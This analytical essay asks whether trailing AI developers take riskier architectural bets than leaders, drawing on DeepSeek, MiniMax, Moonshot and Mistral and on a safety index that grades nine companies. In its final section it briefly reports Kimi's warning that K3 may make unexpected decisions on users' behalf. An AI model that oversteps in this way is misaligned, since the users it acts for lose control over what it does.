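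A few months later, DeepSeek removed one of the two new kinds of attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports that training with sparse attention from the start worked. After initial training, the model was about as good as V4-Pro at the same stage, with a third of the parameters. In the later stage of training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, DeepSeek changed only the data and made "no algorithmic innovation".

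Moonshot's K3 combined the attention method that the AliceAI team copied with a new way for each layer to draw on earlier layers. Kimi estimated that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. On an outside firm's test of office work, only Claude Fable 5 did better than K3.

All these bets on more efficient attention were attempts to save computing power. MiniMax asked whether a company with unlimited computing power would bother with linear or sparse attention. A company short of chips has a reason to try more efficient attention even if it has no rivals, so these bets aren't variance-seeking in the strict sense. None of the companies chose a method it expected to be worse on average.

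Leaders also use attention methods that need less compute. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 among the hybrids. The structure of gpt-oss surprised MiniMax, whose own experiments with sliding windows had failed. But anyone can download gpt-oss and Gemma 4, and OpenAI's and Google's best systems may be designed differently.

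Mistral took a conventional approach. *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. That is close to DeepSeek's R1, released almost a year earlier, which had 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active. The Decoder reported that Mistral's model performed about as well as other open models, and that DeepSeek had released an improved model the day before. The conventional approach thus kept Mistral level with other trailing developers but did not bring it closer to first place.

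OpenAI made the most influential bet of this period while it was a leader. It trained a model to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so that it could solve harder problems by using more computing power on each one. DeepSeek followed in 2025, and its V4 report credits OpenAI's reasoning models and its own with establishing a new way to improve AI. Here the leader tried the unproven method and the company behind adopted it once it seemed to work, the reverse of the basic prediction.

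A published failure can also change what other companies try. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) describes leading a team that was "betting big" on hybrids when MiniMax explained its return to full attention. At first, tscholak feared that the team was about to waste computing power on a dead end, but concluded on a closer reading that MiniMax hadn't ruled hybrids out. Nine months later, Moonshot announced K3, a hybrid.

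### A large budget makes risky research predictable

A leading developer can take as many risks per dollar as one that is behind and still have steadier results. Suppose every experiment costs the same and has an independent 10% chance of producing a breakthrough.

| Experiments a company can afford | Average number of breakthroughs | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Chance of no breakthrough |
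|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 300% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 134% | 59% |
| 50 | 5 | 42% | 0.5% |

The company with one experiment will probably get nothing, while the company with 50 will almost certainly get something. Both chose the same kind of experiment, so the difference comes from their budgets, not their attitudes to risk. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that the smaller company had gambled because it was behind.

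The advantage shrinks if the experiments tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, the overall result of 50 experiments is about as unpredictable as that of five independent ones. DeepSeek trained two V4 models, but they shared most of the new design, so a basic flaw in that design would probably have spoiled both.

Small trials let a developer that is behind run more tests on the same budget. MiniMax tested its choice of experts by training models with 2 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so each trial used less than half a percent of the computing used for M2's full training.

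But MiniMax also learned that small trials can miss important flaws. The computing power needed for a clear result rises steeply as tasks get harder, and some problems appear only in large models. A model's pattern of attention is also set during initial training, and MiniMax found that further training could hardly correct it. A developer that is behind and can afford only one full-size run may therefore have to spend most of its budget on a method before knowing whether it works.

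A leader that can afford two such runs can try the new method in one, use the old method in the other and release the better model. If the new method fails, the leader loses money but still has a competitive product, so it can gamble without risking its lead. But leaders reveal little about how they divide computing power between experiments and final runs, so outsiders can't check how often they train both models.

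Technical progress may reduce the disadvantage of being behind. Lai and colleagues converted a model trained with full attention to sparse attention with almost no loss of quality. A company could therefore train with full attention, the safe method, and gamble only on the conversion.

### Why so few companies can prove little

Even a perfect pattern among these companies would be weak evidence. Suppose all four trailing developers in the first table had bet on untested methods and none of the three leaders had. If rank made no difference, a split that clear would still occur by chance once in 35 times. To have a good chance of detecting a more realistic difference, such as 60% of trailing developers and 40% of leaders making such bets, a researcher would need about 100 companies in each group.

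Three of the four trailing developers are Chinese, and all four let anyone download their models, while the leaders are American and keep their best models private. The trailing developers therefore seem more experimental partly because outsiders can see their experiments. MiniMax is unusual in having explained a failure in detail, and if a leader abandoned a design in private, outsiders would not know about it.

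### Does safety practice follow rank?

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 2026. The table shows the overall results and the grades for risk testing and information sharing.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Testing for risks | Sharing information |
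|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

The three companies with the most capable models are also the top three for safety. If capability and safety were unrelated, the probability of this would be 1 in 84. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), found the same "clear divide" between these three and the rest.

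The grades partly measure how open companies are with the institute. The five companies that returned its survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, hold the top five places. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence they lack for the other four companies. A company that tests carefully but discloses little would get a worse grade than it deserves.

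Company size may explain some of the rest. A thorough test for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether the model has a million users or a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. But Alibaba is very large and still got an F for testing.

National law matters too, though it doesn't produce a simple pattern. The institute attributed the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to China's regulations, because none of the companies had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will manage serious risks. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, a leader in AI regulation, and xAI got an F although it is in the same country as the top three. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most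 such measures are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of them compulsory, which may shrink the gap between companies.

Company culture is another possible cause. The index criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI, and reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Developers that are behind may also test less because their models are less capable. The leader is usually first to build a system with a new dangerous ability, and a developer that is behind may assume its own system can't yet do the same damage.

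Changes over time could help separate these explanations. Between the two editions, grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and rose for Meta, so the lower grades weren't limited to companies that were behind. The institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade doesn't always mean that a company became less careful.

The index reports that the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached a danger limit, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

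The retreat resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader gives up precautions when a rival is close. But Meta also loosened its pledge, although it was behind, and commercial or political pressure could have led all four to loosen their pledges.

In this small group, the developers that took more technical risks didn't consistently have weaker safety practices. DeepSeek tried a bold design and got an F for safety, but Mistral scored lower with a conventional one. OpenAI made an unproven bet on reasoning and came second for safety. The index doesn't grade Moonshot or MiniMax, so two of the trailing developers that experimented most are missing from the comparison.

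### When a bet endangers other people

MiniMax's failed hybrid model mainly hurt the company itself. Users got a model that was worse at complex reasoning, but they could choose another. DeepSeek's unstable training wasted computing power, but the company dealt with the problem before anyone used the models.

A failed bet can harm others if it affects how a model behaves and the developer doesn't notice before release. MiniMax's early tests missed a weakness in reasoning, and a developer's tests could also miss dangerous behaviour. When Kimi announced K3, it warned that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and attributed this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. It advised users who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. Kimi included more than 30 capability results in the announcement and no safety results, although it promised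 a technical report. Once a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can't recall downloaded copies.

A company that has spent most of its budget on one training run has a stronger reason to release a flawed model than a company with a second model ready. A bet on an untested method could therefore lead a company to risk other people's safety, though none of these developers is known to have released a model for that reason.

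A bet on an untested method can be more dangerous if it succeeds than if it fails. DeepSeek was still a few months behind the leaders with V4's new design. If the design had put it ahead, a company graded F for risk testing would have had the most capable AI system.
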